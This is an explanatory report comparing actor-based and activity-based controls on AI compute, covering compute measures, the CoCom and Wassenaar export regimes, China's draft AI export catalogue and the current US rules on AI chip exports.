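# Actor-based and activity-based controls on AI compute

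## How does limiting who gets AI chips differ from limiting how much anyone may compute?

Governments that want to limit dangerous AI can restrict who obtains advanced chips, or they can regulate how much computing goes into a model, whoever builds it. The United States has taken the first approach since October 2022 by requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The European Union's AI Act takes the second, placing extra duties on the provider of a general-purpose model once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Some proposals would go further and forbid anyone, anywhere, to exceed a set amount of computing.

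For a time the United States had rules of both kinds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes an October 2023 executive order and the export controls on chips as the two main elements of the Biden administration's policy on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The order required developers to report very large training runs to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the chip controls stayed in force and have since grown.

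### Why governments can control compute at all

Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to build a model. The standard argument for regulating compute, made by Sastry, Heim and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a handful of companies control its supply. They hold that the other ingredients lack these four properties or share them only in part.

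Leading AI supercomputers are hard to hide because of their size. Each contains tens of thousands of specialised chips and draws tens of megawatts. One Amazon system with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, would need more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. These facilities cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and grid connections, although a determined state might put one underground. Even after finding a facility, an observer cannot tell from outside which model the chips are training, or whether they are training one at all.

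Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. Anyone who wants to run a computation must own chips or rent time on them, and whoever holds the chips can refuse access, if necessary by unplugging them. Data and algorithms can't be controlled this way once they are published, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

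An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody has a comparable scale for a research team's talent. Sastry and colleagues distinguish two things a regulator could measure, the capacity of the hardware and the total computing used to train a particular model. These have different units, and export rules use the first while training rules use the second.

The supply chain for AI chips is very narrow. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made with the most advanced processes. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs. A government with influence over these companies can influence chip sales to buyers across the world. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,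 warns that manufacturing could become less concentrated before engineers finish the more ambitious control mechanisms, some of which need up to four years to develop and another four to spread through the world's stock of chips.

Both kinds of limit are useful only to the extent that compute affects what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years, and that developers kept paying for it because larger training runs reliably produced better models. But better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, and a narrow model, such as one for military use, can be dangerous without much compute.

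In most industries, governments regulate the finished product, but a finished AI model is hard to control because it is a file. Its owner can post it online, a thief can steal it, and a copy runs on far fewer chips than training required. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of models cannot by themselves prevent the gravest harms, and that regulators also need some control over development. Regulators can get that control through compute, which developers need to train models.

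The four properties support limits on who gets chips better than limits on how much anyone may compute. To keep chips from a particular buyer, a government needs excludability and a concentrated supply chain. To limit the size of a training run, it also has to know how the chips were used after delivery, which is where detectability is weakest.

### What triggers a rule, and where it takes effect

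An actor-based control restricts buyers or users based on who they are, as identified by country, headquarters, ownership or a list of names. An activity-based control restricts what anyone may do, such as how large a training run they may carry out.

Under the US chip rules of October 2023, officials would probably approve a licence to ship an H100 to a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud, but would probably refuse one for a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The chip and the destination are the same in both cases, and the planned work could be the same too. This control is actor-based because the decision depends on where the parent company is based. The EU threshold is activity-based because it depends on the size of the training run, whether the developer is French or Chinese.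 Raising a run from 9 × 10^24 operations to 11 × 10^24 brings in the extra duties.

A restriction's trigger is separate from the point where it takes effect. A rule can apply when someone sells a chip, when a customer gets access to a data centre, during a training run, or when a developer releases the finished model. Rules about hardware do not always target buyers, nor do rules about models always target conduct. The US rule of November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres that rent out computing power, but its main trigger is the location of the customer's headquarters. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US letter that required a licence before the finished models Mythos and Fable, made by the American developer Anthropic, could go to any foreign person worldwide. That is also an actor-based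 control, because it depends on the recipient's status.

An activity-based rule can also take effect inside the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a worldwide "pause button". According to Ansari, tamper-proof chips would stop working on a computation once it passed a fixed number of operations, whoever owned the chips. Such chips do not yet exist, and Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development.

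A numerical limit does not make a rule activity-based. US export law sets precise limits on chip speed, but these only determine which chips are controlled. Whether the sale of a controlled chip needs a licence, and whether officials will grant one, depends mostly on the buyer.

Actor-based and activity-based rules require different checks to enforce. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts the available checks into three groups: whether chips remain in an authorised place, whether the people who acquire or use them are legitimate, and whether anyone uses them for a prohibited purpose. An actor-based rule depends chiefly on the first two, while an activity-based rule needs the third. That check is largely missing at present because, as Ansari points out, no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of confirming the training compute that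 developers report.

### Measuring a training run and measuring a chip

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give a short formula for estimating it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

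Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those used to process a given piece of text. Tokens are the fragments, often a word or less, into which developers divide the training text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP.

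The formula leaves out some of the computation that long texts require, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

A regulator can also estimate a training run's compute from the hardware, a method Erben and colleagues prefer for regulation because developers need not disclose how they designed the model. The regulator multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved in practice, typically 20% to 60%. An H100 performs close to 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 would need nearly six months.

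A shortage of chips restricts how fast a developer can compute, while a limit in FLOP restricts the total computation, however long the run takes. A developer short of chips can therefore make up some of the difference by training for longer. But leading training runs usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that any will exceed a year, so the extra time is limited.

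Export rules therefore need a measure of speed, and the US measure is total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out the definition:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation counts as two operations because it is a multiplication followed by an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. According to the technology news site Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The H100 has the same processor with less memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest US controls begin.

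Multiplying by bit length makes chips comparable across number formats. These chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so without the correction a chip's rating would depend on which format its manufacturer chose. Officials can also add up the TPP of many chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the United States never enforced, would have allowed many countries to each import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million over three years, or about 50,000 H100s according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

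### Two aims

Governments and researchers defend these rules for two reasons. One is to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. The other is strategic denial, which means keeping a capability from a rival state to stay ahead of it.

Strategic denial succeeds when the gap between the state imposing the controls and its target stays wide. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, referred to the need to maintain the country's "technological superiority". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that without exports or smuggling the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between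 1.2 and 6.7 times. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead compare the best single chip on each side, and find that approving the H200 reduces the American advantage from 23.6 times to 3.54. Total compute is the more useful measure because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more, but the institute's forecast is sensitive to assumptions about Chinese demand and the number formats developers will use.

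For catastrophic risk, the relevant measure is the danger to the world as a whole. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) values chip monitoring because it can help governments ensure that "no dangerous AI activities occur", a goal that covers friendly countries too. Success here is much harder to observe. A decade without a disaster may mean that the rules worked, the danger was small, or everyone was lucky. In practice, regulators have to rely on indirect measures, such as whether a prohibited training run took place or whether developers carried out safety tests.

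The same event can be a success by one standard and a failure by the other. If American companies doubled their compute while Chinese companies' compute stayed the same, the gap would widen, but the world would be no safer unless the additional American models were safe. A worldwide ceiling at the size of today's largest training run might lower the risk, but it would also let China catch up.

Official explanations often combine two aims, preventing catastrophic harm and strategic denial. CSET reports that the 2023 chip rules were meant to limit China's ability to use large-scale AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Such weapons threaten catastrophic harm, but strategic denial describes the policy better because the concern is what a rival's armed forces might do, and the policy also seeks to preserve American military leadership.

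An actor-based rule can also be aimed mainly at preventing catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keep them from "rogue actors". Activity-based rules are poorly suited to denying rivals a strategic capability, because a limit on everyone restrains the leader first. The table sorts two existing rules and two proposals by type and main concern.

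| Rule | Trigger | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| US chip licences, 2023 version | Actor: the buyer's country or headquarters | Strategic denial |
| Uranium-style chip controls (proposal) | Actor: rogue states and groups | Lower catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act threshold | Activity: training above 10^25 FLOP | Lower systemic risk, including catastrophe |
| Worldwide FLOP cap (proposal) | Activity: any computation above the cap | Lower catastrophic risk |

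## How did export controls move from an embargo on named countries to lists that name none?

Western governments restricted computer exports long before anyone trained a large AI model. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies jointly embargoed the communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). In 1996 they joined other countries, including Russia, in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which publishes lists of arms and sensitive goods and names no country as a target.

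Export controls remained largely actor-based after the lists stopped naming countries. A Wassenaar list specifies which goods governments should control, but each government decides which buyers may have them, based largely on who the buyer is. Previously, a committee in Paris made that decision.

### An embargo with a veto

CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more countries joined by 1953, including West Germany, Canada and Japan, and Australia and Spain later brought the total to 17. No treaty bound them. The CIA described CoCom as a "gentleman's agreement" to coordinate national controls on exports to the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. Neutral producers such as Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside but cooperated informally.

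*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979), describes CoCom's three lists, which covered munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with possible military uses. Most arguments concerned the industrial list, which included jet engines and computers. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive industrial items to communist countries without the committee's permission. They could sell some other items up to a fixed quantity, and the rest if the exporting government monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

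CoCom's lists were secret, but anyone could work out roughly what they covered, because the United States published its own control list and marked the items that it alone controlled. Secrecy mainly protected allied governments at home. With more publicity, some of them might have had to withdraw, either under political pressure or because the embargo conflicted with their own laws.

A French company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Poland had to apply to the French government, which put the request to the committee's weekly meeting in Paris. Approval had to be unanimous, so any member government could block another's sale. In 1977 members rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. A government whose request was rejected could still allow the sale by declaring a national-interest exception, but a State Department official knew of only about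 a dozen such cases in 30 years.

At first, US aid kept the allies in CoCom. In 1949 aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, according to figures the agency took from the economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson. Through the Battle Act, the US threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but it never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but the allies stayed for almost four more decades because CoCom was useful to them too. West German officials thought it restrained Japanese exporters, and Japan could cite the list when China or the Soviet Union pressed it to sell ships or aircraft.

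CoCom treated some targets more strictly than others. During the Korean War its members set up a special committee for China and North Korea and imposed tighter limits on them than on the Soviet Union. They abolished this "China differential" in 1957. By 1979 Britain was proposing to sell Harrier jets to China, and officials in Bonn feared that a new differential, this time in China's favour, might break up CoCom. They argued that all communist countries needed equal treatment, since goods sold to a favoured one could end up in Moscow. In the 1980s the members did give China easier terms than the Soviet Union, and CoCom survived. China's case shows that actor-based controls can change with diplomatic relations, even though a computer sold to the same country could do the same calculations as before.

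### How well the embargo worked

The embargo was broadest during the Korean War. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, fell to 170 by August 1954 and stood at 149 in 1976. The political scientists Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated these figures from national lists and interviews, because CoCom published nothing.

The value of the exceptions members approved also grew, from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Computers made up more than half of that value in every year from 1974 to 1977. American companies, which led the world in computing, were among the most frequent applicants. They made 419 of the 1,087 requests in 1977, even though the United States had a reputation as the strictest member.

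The refusal rate, which was below 3%, leaves out much of the embargo's effect. Companies had little reason to propose sales they expected CoCom to refuse, and governments often settled contentious cases privately instead of bringing them to the committee in Paris. The approval process also slowed trade, adding an average of 40 days to the processing of most US export cases.

The limits of acting alone were already visible. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French company, so the refusal did not keep a computer from Tass. The allies' joint veto was meant to prevent such substitution, but could do so only when they agreed about the danger.

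After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its CoCom partners to adopt a policy of no exceptions, according to a review by the National Academies. Senior politicians also paid more attention to CoCom. Controlled technology still reached the Soviet Union, however. In the best-known case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied machine tools and controllers that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

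The embargo prevented the Eastern Bloc from importing computers on a large scale but did not keep out their designs. Soviet engineers copied IBM's 360 and 370 series, working in part from smuggled machines. Copying gave them usable computers of an older generation, which is roughly the most that a policy of strategic denial can achieve. It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused, because weaknesses in the Soviet economy would have held back its computer industry anyway.

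### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom lost its main target when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Western governments were by then supporting economic reform in Russia and Eastern Europe, and an embargo on those countries worked against that policy. They also wanted Russia to help keep weapons from other states. The members disbanded CoCom on 31 March 1994 but kept many of its restrictions in their national laws while they negotiated a replacement.

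Thirty-three countries approved the Wassenaar Arrangement in July 1996. The founders included Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Hungary and other states that CoCom had targeted. Membership later grew to 42, but China, which CoCom had also targeted, has never joined. The members committed to preventing "destabilizing accumulations" of arms and of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. They also declared that the arrangement was "not directed against any state or group of states".

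| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Soviet Union, China, Eastern Europe | None named |
| Members | 17 allies by the end | 33 founders, including Russia; later 42 |
| Lists | Secret | Public |
| Who decides on a sale | All members, unanimously, for embargoed goods | Each government for itself |
| Legal force | None | None beyond national law |

Wassenaar members exchange information about their exports but have no vote on each other's sales. A government that refuses to allow the export of an item on the more sensitive part of the dual-use list reports the refusal within 30 to 60 days. If another member approves the same sale to the same buyer during the next three years, it must report the approval. These reports make undercutting visible and perhaps embarrassing, but cannot stop it.

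Wassenaar members decide by consensus what goes on the control lists, so a single government can still veto the addition of a new technology. The United States can no longer block a French sale, as it could under CoCom. Russia can block a listing, whereas the Soviet Union had no say in CoCom's decisions.

The shared rules remained partly actor-based. The arrangement deals only with exports to non-members, and its members promise particular restraint towards states whose behaviour is "a cause for serious concern". Each government decides which states those are.

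Evidence of Wassenaar's achievements is harder to find than evidence of CoCom's. Wassenaar's members can point to a shared vocabulary of controlled goods and to some joint restraint, such as a public statement in December 1996 that none of them was supplying arms to the parties fighting in Afghanistan. But members keep the information they exchange confidential, and because the regime has no power over individual sales, there are no vetoes for outsiders to count.

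### Country tiers for computers

In the 1990s, American export rules on powerful computers combined a technical limit with the government's own ranking of buyers. In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed the rules and divided the world into four tiers, in order of increasing security concern. The first tier held close allies, the third included China, Russia and India, and the fourth held states such as Iran and North Korea, to which the United States allowed almost no computer exports.

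The rules measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. For third-tier countries, a sale to a military buyer needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, while a sale to a civilian buyer needed one only above 7,000. A machine between those two speeds could therefore go to a Chinese bank without a licence but not to a Chinese weapons laboratory. The exporter had to find out which kind of customer it had.

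In 1997 American companies sold several high-performance computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Congress then made exporters notify the Commerce Department of proposed sales to countries of concern, so that officials could judge whether each sale needed a licence.

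The technical limit did not last either. By late 2000 the limit for countries of concern was 28,000 MTOPS. It later rose to 85,000, and in January 2002 the President announced an increase to 190,000. That was 27 times the civilian limit of 1996, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. Computers improved so quickly that machines that were rare and militarily sensitive when officials set a limit were ordinary office equipment a few years later.

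GAO reviewed these decisions in a series of reports and was rarely satisfied with the reasons given. The 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that governments could no longer control such computers, partly because they were available worldwide. GAO (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this and had not assessed how countries of concern might use the computers. GAO also testified that third-tier countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers had not told GAO of any sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries.

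By this account the 1996 controls still had some effect when the government loosened them. Two years later, at the end of 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* called the system "ineffective" because a buyer could link many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, and get more speed from the cluster than the rules allowed in a single machine. The two findings are compatible, since foreign rivals had not replaced American supercomputers but large numbers of cheap American machines could. Clustering matters even more for AI, because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips.

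Auditors also could not tell what the limits were for. GAO (2000) told Congress that the executive branch had not clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO (2002) observed that the government's justification had focused on how widely available such computers were, and asked for a more thorough analysis. Officials can use availability to judge whether a control can work, but they cannot judge whether a failing control is worth keeping unless they also know what an adversary could do with the computers.

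By June 2006 the government had replaced the unit with weighted teraflops but kept the country tiers, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second, and the new measure counted only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long. That suited scientific simulation, which needs high precision. AI developers later found that they could train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the measure understated how useful a chip was for AI. Today's chip rules use total processing performance, which also counts operations on shorter numbers.

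### Why Washington acted alone in 2022

The United States had no practical way to get the chip controls it wanted in 2022 through Wassenaar. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in February, was a member and could block any addition to the lists. Even if an addition passed, each member could still approve sales to China. Wassenaar's members had also agreed to prevent dangerous build-ups of arms without targeting any particular country, while American officials wanted to slow China's progress in a mostly commercial technology.

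In October 2022 the Commerce Department therefore imposed its first controls on AI chips under national law and sought allied support afterwards. It could begin alone because most advanced chips depend on American designs, software or machinery, and the United States claims authority over some goods even after they have left the country. It already claimed this authority in the 1970s, when a French company needed a new American licence to resell goods of American origin. The Office of Technology Assessment found that this requirement caused persistent resentment.

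Allies had to act for the policy to last, because Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that Chinese chip factories need. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands began to require licences for more of ASML's lithography machines that September. Neither rule named China, but Japan exempted shipments to 42 friendly countries and territories from individual licences, and China was not among them. In September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, and waived the licence requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent rules. This let a group of governments agree on new items without Russia, while Wassenaar remained in place.

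Some analysts want to make such cooperation permanent. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, and the researcher Emily Weinstein proposed a new body of allied producer countries, modeled on CoCom but with a wider purpose. Its members could control technologies for strategic reasons, including technologies with no direct link to a weapon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain and draw in further countries. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, describes this as an attempt to form a small circle and isolate rivals.

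A successor to CoCom could focus on the narrow supply chain for advanced chips, whereas CoCom had to police ten broad groups of industrial goods. A small club could also include Taiwan, which is home to TSMC but is not a member of Wassenaar. A common rule would prevent a repeat of the Tass affair, in which one ally took the contract that another had refused.

CoCom's record is less encouraging about whether allies would accept a veto. They accepted one in 1950, when they depended on American aid, traded little with the Soviet bloc and feared a Soviet attack. Today they trade heavily with China and disagree about how much of a threat it is. Even during the Cold War, French officials complained to American researchers that the embargo was "against the spirit of detente", and German officials expected that any attempt to give CoCom formal legal status would destroy it. Looser coordination, in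 which each government adopts matching rules under its own law, requires less of the allies and is closer to what they have done since 2023. However, any government can then relax its own rule without asking the others.

### China's draft list

China has now proposed its own AI export controls, in language close to Wassenaar's. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and the ministries invited comments until 15 November (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026). It would ban exports of 14 and restrict 26. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the commerce ministry said the revision was not directed at any specific country, region or entity.

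For large models, the main tests are technical. The journalist Rong Zhihui (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that a model's core technology would need an export licence if the model met any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. The first is ten times the EU's training threshold. Unlike the old MTOPS limits, the ranking test moves with the technology and never needs raising. But a model can enter or leave the top ten when a competitor releases something new, so developers may find the test hard to plan around.

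The draft would also ban the export of models of any size trained on what China classes as core national data. It would ban exports of high-performing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) if their developers built them mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Less sensitive agents would need a licence if, for example, they could coordinate at least 60 copies at once or choose reliably among 200 outside tools.

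The draft looks like an activity-based control because it specifies a number of operations, but it would not limit training. A Chinese company could train a model of any size at home and would need permission only to transfer the technology abroad. China is also unlikely to treat all foreigners the same. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register each transfer and state the recipient, its country and its intended use of the technology. Officials will have that information when they decide on licences. The ministry has also promised easier treatment for some exchanges among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China set up. Like the Wassenaar lists, the draft names no enemy but lets officials treat buyers differently.

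The ministry's stated reasons are national security and the global risks of AI. A spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that hostile groups could use some of the technologies, such as AI that writes malicious code, to attack critical systems, and that controls would help keep AI under human control (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead describes the draft as part of China's efforts to keep technology it considers vital to its competition with Washington.

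The exemptions fit the second account better, at least for large models. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, and developers who publish a model openly in future could get a licence automatically. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces. Rong points out that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks among the world's ten best models but would face no real restriction because anyone can already download it. A government mainly worried about misuse by strangers would be unlikely to exempt a powerful model on the ground that it is already public.

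The draft would restrain the sale of unpublished technology and of the companies that own it. Rong traces this concern to Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent. Under the temporary registration rule, a company must now report such a change of control before it happens. DeepSeek and another leading developer, MiniMax, had completed registrations within a week of the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian, and went ahead with open releases and licences to foreign users.

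## How do United States rules decide who may obtain AI chips?

Before shipping Nvidia H200s to a data-centre company in Malaysia, a supplier must check whether US law covers the chip, whether the destination requires a licence, and who owns the buyer. If the sale needs a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to grant one. Most of these rules depend on the buyer's identity, so anyone they exclude has a reason to buy under another name. Hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have probably reached China despite the rules.

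### Which chips the rules cover

The controls of October 2022 applied to a chip if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Fast links matter for training on large clusters. Nvidia cut the link speed of its H100 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result legally in China as the H800.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of link speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough to put a chip in the strictest category. It also added a second measure:

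performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip also falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Without this test, a manufacturer could split one powerful chip into several smaller ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, for the buyer to link together. To stay under the density limit, a chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need an area of about 794 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece. The H100 has more than three times that TPP and an area of 814 square millimetres.

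A lower category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly missed both tests. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's China-specific chips made up around 15% of its sales while they were legal, from late 2022 to October 2023 and from about February 2024 to April 2025. The second period ended when the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well.

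### Where the chip is going

US export rules sort countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. It has more than 20 members, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China and name Macau separately. Exports of covered chips need a licence for Group D:5, and also for Groups D:1 and D:4, which contain countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology, such as Saudi Arabia in D:4. A Japanese company buying for a data centre in Japan needs no licence.

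The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it and restores the earlier country groups, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. The bureau warns that it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or a worse position in the US export system.

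The new requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore receive H200s in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. The bureau uses nationality as a proxy for trustworthiness. This is cheaper than inspecting every data centre, but it puts honest Malaysian companies at a disadvantage because of what others in their country may have done.

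Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South East Asian countries, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot ship servers already on order, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

### Who the buyer is

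The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom exports need a licence. The requirement can cover much more than AI chips. When the United States listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, American suppliers needed licences to sell it even ordinary components. But a listed company can avoid the requirement by setting up a new company that is not on the list.

A sale of AI chips needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. A Chinese company might still get round the rule by concealing its connection to a subsidiary, or by having a nominally independent company buy the chips.

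The United States has an ownership test, but it is not in force. Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, often called the 50 percent rule, a company would face the same restrictions as its listed owners if together they held at least half of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the delay to the trade truce between the United States and China.

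The suspension probably matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already catches most Chinese subsidiaries. However, that test may miss joint ventures. If three listed Chinese companies each own a fifth of a Singaporean firm, the firm may have no Chinese parent, yet the 50 percent rule would cover it. The November 2026 rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

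### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The US government claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export rules to a foreign-made chip if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. The rule also covers chips from factories whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software, including TSMC's factories.

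The United States used a version of this rule against Huawei in 2020, cutting off the company's access to TSMC, and wrote another version for advanced chips in October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope of the version for advanced chips. A Taiwanese supplier shipping H200s to Malaysia therefore has the same legal duties as a supplier in California. A December 2024 rule extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods and revised the controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment (Covington, 2024).

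A chip factory may not know what a customer's design is for, and a Chinese designer could misdescribe it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this problem by requiring factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips, unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list or the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. Since November 2026 they have had fewer ways to show this, and the ways that remain depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. How the rule treats a chip therefore depends on who designed it as well as on its technical properties.

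### How officials decide on a licence

Officials review some licence applications with a presumption of approval, some with a presumption of denial, and others case by case, so a licence requirement does not always lead to a refusal. Until January 2026, applications to send the most advanced chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some of these sales to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read and write memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limit and still face a presumption of denial.

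The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States, with no Chinese owner, must test samples from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users with links to China and seven other places.

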